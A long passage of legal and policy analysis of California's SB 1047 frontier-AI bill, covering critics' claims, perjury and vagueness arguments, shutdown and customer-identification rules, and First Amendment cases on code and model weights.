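Critics also exaggerated how the Division would be funded. An introduction to an a16z podcast on the bill described it as "funded by the fees and fines on developers". The February text allowed fees up to the reasonable cost of running the office, and the Division could spend them only after the legislature appropriated the money. The text did not direct any fines to the Division, so Chilson's worry about the CAIP draft, that an agency would profit from finding violations, does not apply to California's bill.

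### Did developers have to prove a negative?

Chilson objected mainly that SB 1047 required developers to "prove a negative to a hostile regulator before proceeding". He argued that they would have to show in advance that their product could never cause catastrophic damage. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* similarly claimed that the limited duty exemption would force developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

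This is partly right as a description of the positive safety determination. To "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a capability, a developer still has to prove a negative, which is not easy. Testers can show that a model is able to help with a bioweapon much more easily than they can show that it is not, because somebody may later find a prompt or a modification that they missed. The definition made the task harder by counting capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out.

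But developers could proceed without making the determination if they took the precautions the bill otherwise required, and for a frontier model most presumably would have done so. The coalition's letter made the same mistake about the exemption, the new name for the determination. A developer that did not qualify for the exemption could still proceed, but had to carry out the ordinary duties.

The other route also had drawbacks. The February text required the safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harms. The June text partly clarified this standard by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It also made the exemption easier to meet, since developers had to give only reasonable assurance that a model had no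 hazardous capability, where previously they had to exclude the possibility.

When Chilson wrote, the Senate had already passed the bill, and the June amendments were under way or complete. In June the committee removed the exemption, leaving developers with a duty to assess the model and to hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. By August, the California Legislature had reduced the general standard to "reasonable care" and excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, such as from a chemistry textbook. "Prove a negative" is therefore a fair criticism of one optional procedure in the early bill but a poor description of the final bill.

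### The governor's emergency authority

Chilson wrote that under SB 1047 "additional emergency authorities would be given to the governor", which could lead readers to assume that the bill had emergency powers like the seizures and moratoriums in the CAIP draft.

The February text required the Division to publish guidance on which AI incidents were likely to qualify as a state of emergency under existing California law, and on what the governor could order after proclaiming one. The Division also had to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when a proclamation might be necessary. The bill specified that the guidance would not "limit, modify, or restrict" the governor's authority, and no provision expanded that authority.

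A civil libertarian might still object that the governor would declare an AI emergency more readily if an office had drawn up lists of them. That is possible, but a written list could also make it harder to declare an emergency that was not on it. Either way, the power would have come from the state's existing emergency statute, and Chilson's claim about new authority was false.

### Perjury and prison

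The claim that they could go to prison frightened developers most. Y Combinator wrote in a letter opposing the bill that, because of the perjury penalty, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". He replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, which excludes good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model, and harm the model later causes.

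Wiener was right about the law on perjury. Even a16z's lawyers conceded that he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", though they preferred the term "willfulness". The firm's podcast introduction was more carefully worded than Y Combinator's letter. It mentioned jail only for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the Division, which is accurate if the misrepresentation is deliberate.

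The better argument in a16z's letter was about the judgements that officers had to swear to. Perjury law works well for facts that the signer knows, such as an address or last year's income. By the summer, SB 1047 required an officer to describe the critical harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that the company's own safety protocol would fail to prevent them. a16z predicted that officers would face criminal liability for leaving out some dire possibility, "regardless of likelihood", and that lawyers would respond by listing every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates useless.

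The first prediction goes too far, because an honest omission is not a lie. But suppose a safety engineer emails the chief technology officer to warn that the model might help with cyberattacks. The officer thinks the engineer is wrong and signs a certificate that plays down the risk. If an attack follows, a prosecutor could show the jury the email, and the officer would have to explain what he believed when he signed. He would probably be acquitted, if he were charged at all. Many people would still prefer not to sign, or would stop encouraging engineers to send such emails. Losing those warnings would be bad for safety as well as for the officer.

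The perjury provisions expanded while this argument went on. In the February and April texts, they applied only to the certificate that a developer filed before training. The June text extended them to the certificate filed after training and to the yearly one. Wiener's letter of 1 July defended the perjury rule without mentioning the expansion, and the legislature removed the rule in August.

Although critics exaggerated the risk of prison, Wiener's letter was also misleading, because it understated the risk of a fine. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. In fact, the 5 June text let the attorney general sue over any violation, and it let a court impose the civil penalty even if nobody had been harmed. In the committee's summary of the next round of amendments, the penalty was still separate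 from the remedies that depended on harm or an imminent threat.

### Can a vague standard work like a licence?

By August, most of the objections that depended on particular clauses had lost their target. The one that survived was about vagueness. Chilson counted more than 30 variations of the word "reasonable" in the bill and accused its drafters of having "hidden their authoritarianism" in such language. Without the accusation, the argument is a serious one:

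1. The law forbids a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody can say in advance how much risk is unreasonable, because there are no agreed tests and no court has ever decided a case.
3. A wrong guess could be extremely expensive.
4. A prudent developer therefore asks the officials who might sue whether they object, and does not release the model until they have answered.

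If developers behave this way, an official can exercise the power of a licensing board just by sounding unhappy on the telephone. Unlike a board, the official does not have to publish criteria, meet deadlines, explain a refusal or allow an appeal. The developer also gets less protection than a licence would give it. Even if the official is encouraging, the developer has no document that would stop the official's successor from suing.

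The a16z letter gives another reason to think that guidance would have had this effect. Courts and regulators often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, even when the guidelines are not binding. A developer that departed from them could expect the departure to be used against it in court.

Wiener answered the charge of vagueness by saying that he had been asking both firms for better wording for months and had received none. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the standard any clearer. A stronger answer is that "reasonable" is among the most common words in American law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis began by noting that Californians are already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care". Surgeons and bridge engineers work under similar standards without seeking the attorney general's approval for each operation or bridge. The word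 also protects defendants, because deleting "unreasonable" from "unreasonable risk" would have banned any model that carried any risk.

Surgeons, however, can learn what reasonable care is from many decades of cases and professional practice, while frontier developers in 2024 had voluntary commitments and a few years of experience. Ordinary negligence law also generally applies only after somebody is hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have applied its standard to the decision to release a model. The comparison with surgeons shows that such a standard can work once a profession has matured, but the first AI company sued by a state would have little precedent or established practice to rely on.

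The size of the penalties matters to the third step. If the developer of the $150 million model sees a one-in-ten chance that a court would call the release unreasonable, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $1.5 million. A company that hopes to earn tens of millions of dollars a month from the model would not delay it for that. An order to delete the weights would destroy the whole investment and the income from it, but a court could order deletion only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. For a developer that honestly thought its model was safe, the fine was too small, and deletion too unlikely, to make official approval a practical necessity.

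Companies may defer to officials for other reasons, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6. A large company has many dealings with government and may not want a quarrel over one model. This suggests that informal licensing is a real danger, but that it can occur without a vague statute.

The drafters could have reduced the problem with a safe harbour, a clause that protects any developer that follows published standards, but the February and June texts contain none. A safe harbour would have given developers the certainty they wanted. It would also have given more power to the people who wrote the standards, since few companies would dare to depart from them. Civil libertarians have to choose between an uncertain rule that courts interpret and a clear rule that an agency writes. From their point of view, SB 1047's early versions were the worst arrangement because they combined an uncertain rule with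 a powerful agency.

a16z raised a constitutional version of the argument as well. Laws must give fair notice of what they forbid, and courts are especially strict about vague laws that carry criminal penalties. Once the legislature had removed the perjury provisions, that argument lost much of its force.

### The August amendments

The legislature made its last major changes to the bill on 19 and 22 August, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that developers would now submit statements about their safety practices, which "do not have the same legal weight" as certificates under penalty of perjury. The amendments also lowered the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care and removed the Frontier Model Division. Developers would send their statements to the attorney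 general.

The bill still included a Board of Frontier Models, whose main job was to approve regulations from the Government Operations Agency, including the yearly update of the computing thresholds. It also required developers to publish their safety protocols so that outsiders could judge them too, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

The final bill kept its central prohibition. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, a developer that found an unreasonable risk of critical harm could not use the model or provide it to others. The developer still made that judgement first. In the terms used for the other proposals, the final bill was self-certification with a yearly audit and the threat of a lawsuit.

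### The votes and the veto

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 1047 by 9–0 on 2 April, according to Plural Policy (2024), and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The public fight came later, and in July Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day by 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had been considerably weakened since May.

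Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reported that he had highlighted concerns about which models it covered. The civil-liberties critics got the result they wanted, but Newsom's objection was to the bill's scope, whereas theirs was that it censored developers, gave officials too much power or amounted to a licence. Newsom did not turn against regulating frontier models in general. After the veto he convened a group of experts to advise the state on them, as Senator Scott Wiener's office noted when Wiener returned with a new bill.

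## What did SB 1047's shutdown and customer-identification rules require?

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own covered models. It would also have required the largest data centres to be able to cut off a customer and to keep records of who bought their computing power. No version let an official order a shutdown without going to court. On one reading, the early wording made developers responsible for stopping copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. The legislature fixed this, but the final bill still let the attorney general ask for customer records without a warrant.

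### Three powers called a kill switch

Both critics of SB 1047 and the California Senate Judiciary Committee used the phrase "kill switch." The committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), used it for the developer's duty to build a shutdown capability. In the public debate, people also came to use it for a cloud company's duty to be able to stop a customer's work and a court's power to order a shutdown or the deletion of model weights.

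Before training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and had to describe the conditions for one in its safety protocol. The developer wrote those conditions and decided when they were met. Early versions of the bill let the Frontier Model Division add criteria for the protocol through its guidance, so the division could probably have told developers which events called for a shutdown. Under the final bill, developers only had to consider official guidance. They also had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model.

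The cloud company's duty was vaguer. The February text required it to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency", but did not define an emergency or specify who could declare one. The final enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the word "emergency" and required cloud companies to be able to stop any resources that a large customer was using to train or operate models, whether or not those were covered models.

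Cloud companies can already cut off customers who do not pay, so the shutdown duty would have added little to their technical abilities. A civil libertarian would worry more about who could order them to cut off a customer. The bill gave no official that power, but it also did not require officials to get a court order before asking for a cutoff. If the attorney general's office had called with concerns about a customer, the company could have cut the customer off voluntarily, and the bill would have given the customer no procedure for objecting.

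Only a court could compel a shutdown, and only after the attorney general had sued. Under the February text, a judge could order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This limit applied to the paragraph on injunctions and deletion, but not to the next paragraph, which listed shutdown orders among the "other relief" that a court could grant. Both legislative committees nevertheless summarized the limit as covering shutdown orders too.

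The final bill did not mention shutdown orders or deletion, but it allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief that a court considered appropriate, which was broad enough to include both. The requirement of harm or an imminent threat now applied to the civil penalty against developers but no longer to injunctions, and this change removed an explicit safeguard against court-ordered deletion. A judge would still have applied the ordinary rules for injunctions, which usually require a good reason for such a drastic order.

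| Power | Who could use it | Condition in the February text | Condition in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | Its developer | The conditions in the developer's own protocol | The same |
| Stop a customer's work | The cloud operator | An "emergency", which the bill did not define | None stated |
| Order a shutdown or deletion | A court, if the attorney general sued | A violation; for deletion, also harm or an imminent threat | A violation; the bill names neither remedy but allows injunctions |

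### Ten thousand copies

The developer's duty caused the most alarm among people who publish open-weight models. Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing power to train a covered model. It runs the model on its own website and publishes the weights under a standard licence, and 10,000 people download them.

The February text of California's SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to cover any individual, company or private group. If "a person" meant anybody, the developer had to be able to stop every copy, including those on other people's computers. If it meant the person carrying out the shutdown, the developer had to be able to stop only the copies on computers it owned or rented.

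The drafters probably intended the narrower reading, because the same definition also had to work for cloud operators. But a developer that guessed wrong could face a penalty of millions of dollars. After three rounds of amendments, the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still contained the wording.

On the broader reading, no developer could both publish its weights and comply. Anybody who has the weights can run them on a computer with no internet connection. A developer could distribute them with software that checks for a shutdown signal, but a user could run them with different software. A court order would not have helped much either, because an injunction generally binds only the parties to a lawsuit and people acting together with them, not strangers who have downloaded the weights.

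A developer was exempt from the shutdown requirement only if it had made a positive safety determination. As with the bill's other duties, this exemption was of little use to frontier developers.

By 5 June, the definition covered only computers that the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster owned or used by agreement. It also excluded copies people obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. A standard open licence fits that description, because anybody can accept it and nobody negotiates its terms. The 10,000 downloaded copies were therefore exempt, including any that ran in a large data centre.

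The exclusion could have given a developer that checked who was getting its model a heavier shutdown duty than one that did not. If a developer had reviewed each applicant before handing over the weights, as Meta did at first with LLaMA, its licences would have been discretionary. Copies that approved applicants ran in a large data centre would then have counted towards a full shutdown.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the complaint and proposed a simpler definition, based on whether the developer controlled the copy. Developers could then build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model instead of into the model itself. The committee told open-source developers that the models they downloaded would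 contain no "immutable kill switch".

The committee's draft covered only derivatives under the developer's control, but did not set the same limit for the covered model itself. The final bill applied that limit to both. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". In the example, the company had to be able to turn off its website and any other copies it ran, but none of the 10,000 downloads.

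### The legal risk from modified copies

Under the final bill, a developer did not have to shut down copies of its model that other people had downloaded, but it could still be liable for what they did with them. Before releasing a model, it had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives, including those outside its control, from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Its tests also had to address what people might do to the model later, such as removing its safeguards.

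Suppose one of the 10,000 downloaders removes the safeguards and gets precise instructions for a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid. The attorney general could sue the developer as well as pursue the attacker, but the attack alone would not make the developer liable. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how carefully the developer had investigated the risk, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers.

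If the company had tested the model without safeguards and found that it gave little help with cyberattacks, it would have a good defence. Without that test, it could owe up to $12 million for a first violation (10 percent of its computing cost), plus damages, which the bill did not cap and which could be much larger.

The Assembly committee doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of modified copies. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible until somebody fine-tuned the model with at least 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train a covered model. Much less fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. According to OpenAI, as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to do so, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting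 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

The final bill may have reduced this risk by accident. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was therefore not a derivative, even though cheap fine-tuning worried people most. A court might have avoided this result by finding that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm. The legislature probably meant the $10 million figure to protect small companies that adapt models, not to release the original developer from responsibility for cheap modifications.

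### What open-source developers wanted

In April 2024, Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, criticized SB 1047 and argued that the law should regulate the deployment of models but not the release of weights. This would have solved the shutdown problem, because whoever runs a model can also stop it. It would also have left the state with no claim against a developer that carelessly published a model capable of helping someone make a bioweapon. The person who deployed the model would be liable, but a civil penalty is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

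In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all support open development, also sent Wiener a joint letter of concern. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face is the main website for sharing them.

The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on a user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use. This is a good argument about ordinary misuse, which the bill did not cover, but it is weaker for harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, where the attacker could never pay and the developer may have been the only party able to prevent the harm cheaply.

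Wiener responded to open-source developers mainly by amending the bill. The amendments narrowed the shutdown duty, exempted cheaper models, and reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community. They did not satisfy developers who objected to any legal responsibility for copies they could no longer change or recall. Meeting that objection would have required exempting open-weight models from the bill's central rule.

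### The records that cloud companies had to keep

The know-your-customer rule applied to operators of a "computing cluster", a group of machines on a fast network that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the numerical precision developers commonly used for training. The rule therefore covered only a few very large data centres and was much narrower than the surveillance of personal computers that Howard had predicted in 2023.

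An operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, but the bill did not specify over what period. Almost any chip could eventually perform 10^26 operations, so a cautious operator might have identified more customers than the legislature intended. The cost threshold suggests a sensible limit of about $100 million of computing power, though an order large enough to produce a covered model by fine-tuning might also have counted.

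For each such customer, the final text required the operator to collect or keep:

- the customer's identity and business purpose
- how the customer paid, including details such as card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers
- the email address and telephone number used to verify the customer's identity
- the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each connection or administrative action

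The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The February text had instead covered plans to deploy one, which made little sense for a rule about training-scale computing. The operator had to check the information again whenever a customer placed another order of that size.

Operators had to keep "appropriate records" of what they had done under these rules for seven years and hand them over on request. In early versions, both the Frontier Model Division and the attorney general could request the records. After the legislature removed the Division in August, only the attorney general could. The text did not require a warrant, a subpoena, any suspicion of wrongdoing or notice to the customer. It is not entirely clear whether the attorney general could get the customer's details or only evidence that the operator had followed the rules, but a broad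 reading would include both.

The records could have revealed a lot about the people doing the work, because a log of connections shows when each engineer was active and often roughly where. The records would not have included prompts, training data or the contents of a model. The final bill let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's, which protected employees' names, but operators would still have kept the logs.

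In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested before a neutral decision-maker had a chance to review the demand. A cloud company that refused a request under SB 1047 would have faced a civil lawsuit, where it could presumably have argued that the request was improper. The rule might have survived for that reason, but it would have been much safer from a constitutional challenge if the bill had explicitly let operators contest a request before risking a penalty.

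The *Patel* decision protected hotels but not their guests. Under long-standing law, people generally have little constitutional protection for the business records a company keeps about them, although the Supreme Court has made an exception for detailed records of a phone's location. Customers of a computing cluster would therefore have depended mainly on its operator to object for them. An operator could have afforded to object, because the final penalties were at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

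A second identification rule in the February text applied to developers. Before releasing a model that lacked a safety determination, a developer had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that harms could be traced to the model and to "any user responsible". An open-weight developer might have felt pressure to register everyone who downloaded its model. The Assembly committee's amendments removed the reference to users, so developers only had to make harms traceable to the model. This change benefited anonymous users but received much less attention than the kill switch.

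### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group in San Francisco, sent its comments on SB 1047 to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024. Its official position was "support if amended", but it wrote that it could not support the bill as written (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2024). It suggested amending the bill to focus on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. That change would have dropped or set aside most of the safety rules.

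EFF supported CalCompute because it wanted an alternative to a market that only large companies could afford to enter. It asked the state to fund the cluster fully and keep it independent of the companies it would compete with. It worried that the rest of the bill would have the opposite effect, because only the richest companies could work out how to comply with its unclear rules. It also thought the focus on future catastrophes distracted from harms AI was already causing.

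EFF's letter objected that the bill defined a safety incident partly as a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model without explaining what counted as sustained or unsafe. The bill's list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats of "comparable severity", and EFF asked who would judge that, by what measure and with whose input. These criticisms were fair. The final bill replaced the first phrase with a test of whether an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It kept the comparable-severity clause, changing "threats" to "grave harms", but left EFF's questions unresolved.

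EFF also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. Like Y Combinator's letter, it overstated the risk of prosecution. EFF's objection to the 30-day grace period for reporting good-faith errors was stronger, because the period began when training ended and a dangerous capability might not be discovered until long afterward. Neither objection applied to the final bill.

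EFF borrowed an example from Narayanan and Kapoor to show how hard it is to build a "safe" model. A phishing email looks much like any other email, and the malicious part is usually the linked website or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. SB 1047 did not require developers to prevent all misuse, though the example is a good argument against such a requirement. The damage from an ordinary phishing campaign would have fallen far below the bill's threshold of $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.

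In the strongest part of its letter, EFF objected that the bill did not explain how the Division, the attorney general or other law-enforcement agencies could demand customer records or shutdowns. EFF warned that this "opens the door to troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully.

The final bill only partly addressed this concern. It removed the Division's access to the records and let companies withhold individual employees' names. But the attorney general could still request records without stating a reason, and the bill still did not specify who, if anyone, could ask an operator to cut off a customer. Two short clauses could have settled most of this by requiring a court order for any official shutdown demand and a subpoena for customer records.

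### Where other civil-liberties groups stood

On 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its list of supporters and opponents. It again listed EFF under "support if amended", this time with Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. The list did not include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group.

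The absence of the ACLU and FIRE from the list of registered opponents is not evidence that they approved of SB 1047, because they may have been undecided or busy with other bills. It does mean that, at least until mid-June, the charge of authoritarianism came mainly from libertarian writers, software developers and investors. The registered opponents were mostly business associations, some with no obvious connection to frontier AI, such as the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance.

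## Are model weights and AI outputs protected speech?

Publishing model weights probably counts as expression in some cases, but most releases of a frontier model are closer to distributing a machine. AI outputs have a better claim to protection, because people have a right to receive information even when its source has no free-speech rights. The Supreme Court has not settled either question. The leading American decisions on software concern encryption, DVD copy protection and 3D-printed guns, and both sides in the licensing debate have had to rely on them.

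Some critics cited poor precedents for the claim that code is protected speech. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress called the California bill a prior restraint on speech, "in this case, code", and cited two Supreme Court cases. *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) was about indecent material on the internet, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) was about selling violent video games to children. In both cases, the Court protected what people read or saw on a screen but did not decide whether the underlying program is speech. The decisions that do address programs come from the federal appeals courts, one level below the Supreme Court.

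### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two short computer programs, and in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" any of these. They exempted the paper only after he sued. Under the rules that later replaced the State Department's, putting encryption software on the internet generally counted as exporting it, while printing the same code in a book generally did not.

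A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by 2–1 in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) distinguished between source code, which programmers write in a language that people can read, and object code, which a computer runs. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Snuffle was a good example. It took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything as submitted, because Bernstein had left out an essential component. He also meant it partly as a political statement, to argue that the export rules absurdly restricted encryption but not a closely related technique.

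The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a small amount of functionality could not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech. Her example remains relevant because people now routinely give computers orders in plain English.

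Her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she did not rule on object code because Snuffle had not involved any. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas. But he thought most people who receive encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than discussing ideas.

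The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. That panel never decided the case, which became moot. The opinion therefore binds no court, including those in California, where a challenge to SB 1047 would probably have begun, although it is one of the opinions people cite most often for the slogan "code is speech".

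Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar challenge because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but that he might need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

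Although Martin held that Junger's programs were speech, he wrote that courts should consider their function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating them, and that national security could outweigh the interest in speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. By then the Commerce Department had loosened its regulations, so Martin sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new ones, without deciding whether Junger had a right to post the programs.

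The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), did test such a right, and the publisher lost. Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, on his website. Film studios sued under a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code can be speech, and went further than Fletcher by including object code, since experienced programmers can read some of it. It still upheld an order that kept DeCSS off his website.

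The court reasoned that the statute applied to DeCSS because of what the program made a computer do, even if it also conveyed information to programmers. It compared the program to a skeleton key. A law against skeleton keys would not become censorship just because somebody had engraved a slogan on one. The court distinguished a program from a recipe because a cook has to read, understand and act on a recipe, whereas a program can run after one click from a person who understands nothing about it.

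Together, *Junger* and *Corley* establish that source code can be expression and that the government can still regulate its function. Both courts looked to intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a rule that serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A developer who argued only that code is speech would therefore lose a challenge to a well-drafted rule about dangerous functions.

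### Files for printing guns

The most important recent decision comes from a long dispute over files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anybody with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol without a serial number. The federal government first tried to stop the company with export rules. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend those rules while the case continued, but did not decide whether the files were speech. The company later settled with the government, but *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that in 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anybody in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer.

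The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected the company's challenge on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover all code. A publisher must first show that the use of the code that the law restricts involves communicating ideas. Code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression gets no First Amendment review.

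Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use, while a program can perform a task without conveying anything to anyone. Nor is it enough that a thing *could* teach somebody something. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she observed that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to show how to rob a bank. Under her test, a court looks at the following:

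- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in practice
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The court never applied this test to the gun files because the company had not explained what most of them contained or how people used them. The company had listed many types of file, some of them plain text about firearms law, but had declined the trial judge's invitation to add the missing facts. The appeals court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether a file for printing a pistol is speech.

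Both sides misdescribed the ruling. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), a statement from the company's fellow plaintiff, attributed the loss largely to technicalities. That understates the ruling's importance, because every software publisher in three states must now meet a new test. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a gun-control group that had supported New Jersey, claims too much in its headline, because a better-drafted complaint might still reveal a barrier. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is more accurate. It reported that technology companies had gained a possible defence whose strength would depend on how expressive judges found their code.

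The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. The Court then directed New Jersey to respond, according to a 25 September report (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). This does not commit the justices to taking the case. If they took it and sided with the company, people who publish source code would benefit most. A developer that published weights would still have to show that weights are communicative.

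### The case for weights as speech

A developer that releases an open-weight model usually publishes the model's weights and source code for running it. The encryption cases apply directly to the source code, which engineers wrote and other engineers can read. The weights are only numbers. Snuffle filled fewer than four pages, but printing a model's 70 billion weights at 5,000 numbers per page would take 14 million pages.

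The best argument for protecting weights is that publishing them lets researchers state a result exactly and lets others check it. Researchers download published models, look for hidden flaws, modify them and publish the results, often as new weights. If a paper claims that a training method makes a model more honest, another laboratory needs the model to test the claim properly. Publishing source code did the same for cryptographers, and Fletcher gave much the same reason for protecting it, since other cryptographers could compile the code and test whether the method was secure.

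Students and faculty at the University of California, along with researchers from more than 20 other institutions, said that SB 1047 would chill open releases "to the detriment of our research", according to Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*. Damage to research does not in itself violate the First Amendment, but it would become part of a constitutional case if publishing weights is a form of scientific communication.

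The critics can also argue from the cases that usefulness alone does not disqualify a publication from protection, or Bernstein's and Junger's programs would have failed at the start. They can add that weights are not disqualified just because most people cannot read them, since *Corley* extended protection to object code. In that case, the Second Circuit thought a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

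### Does anybody write or read weights?

Three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, gave the most direct reply. They disagreed with one another about whether SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objection was weak. Their argument about weights runs as follows:

1. No human writes weights. A computer sets them during training.
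2. No human can read them. Leading experts needed months, and a great deal of computing power, to begin to understand one medium-sized model.
3. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expression when somebody intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it.
4. Raw weights carry no such message, so they will "almost never be the expression of any human being".

The first premise is true, but a publisher does not always need human authorship to claim First Amendment protection, although it makes the claim easier. It would be surprising if the government could ban an astronomer's published table of brightness measurements because a telescope recorded the numbers. Publishers also have First Amendment rights in material that other people created, as when a radio host broadcasts a recording he was given.

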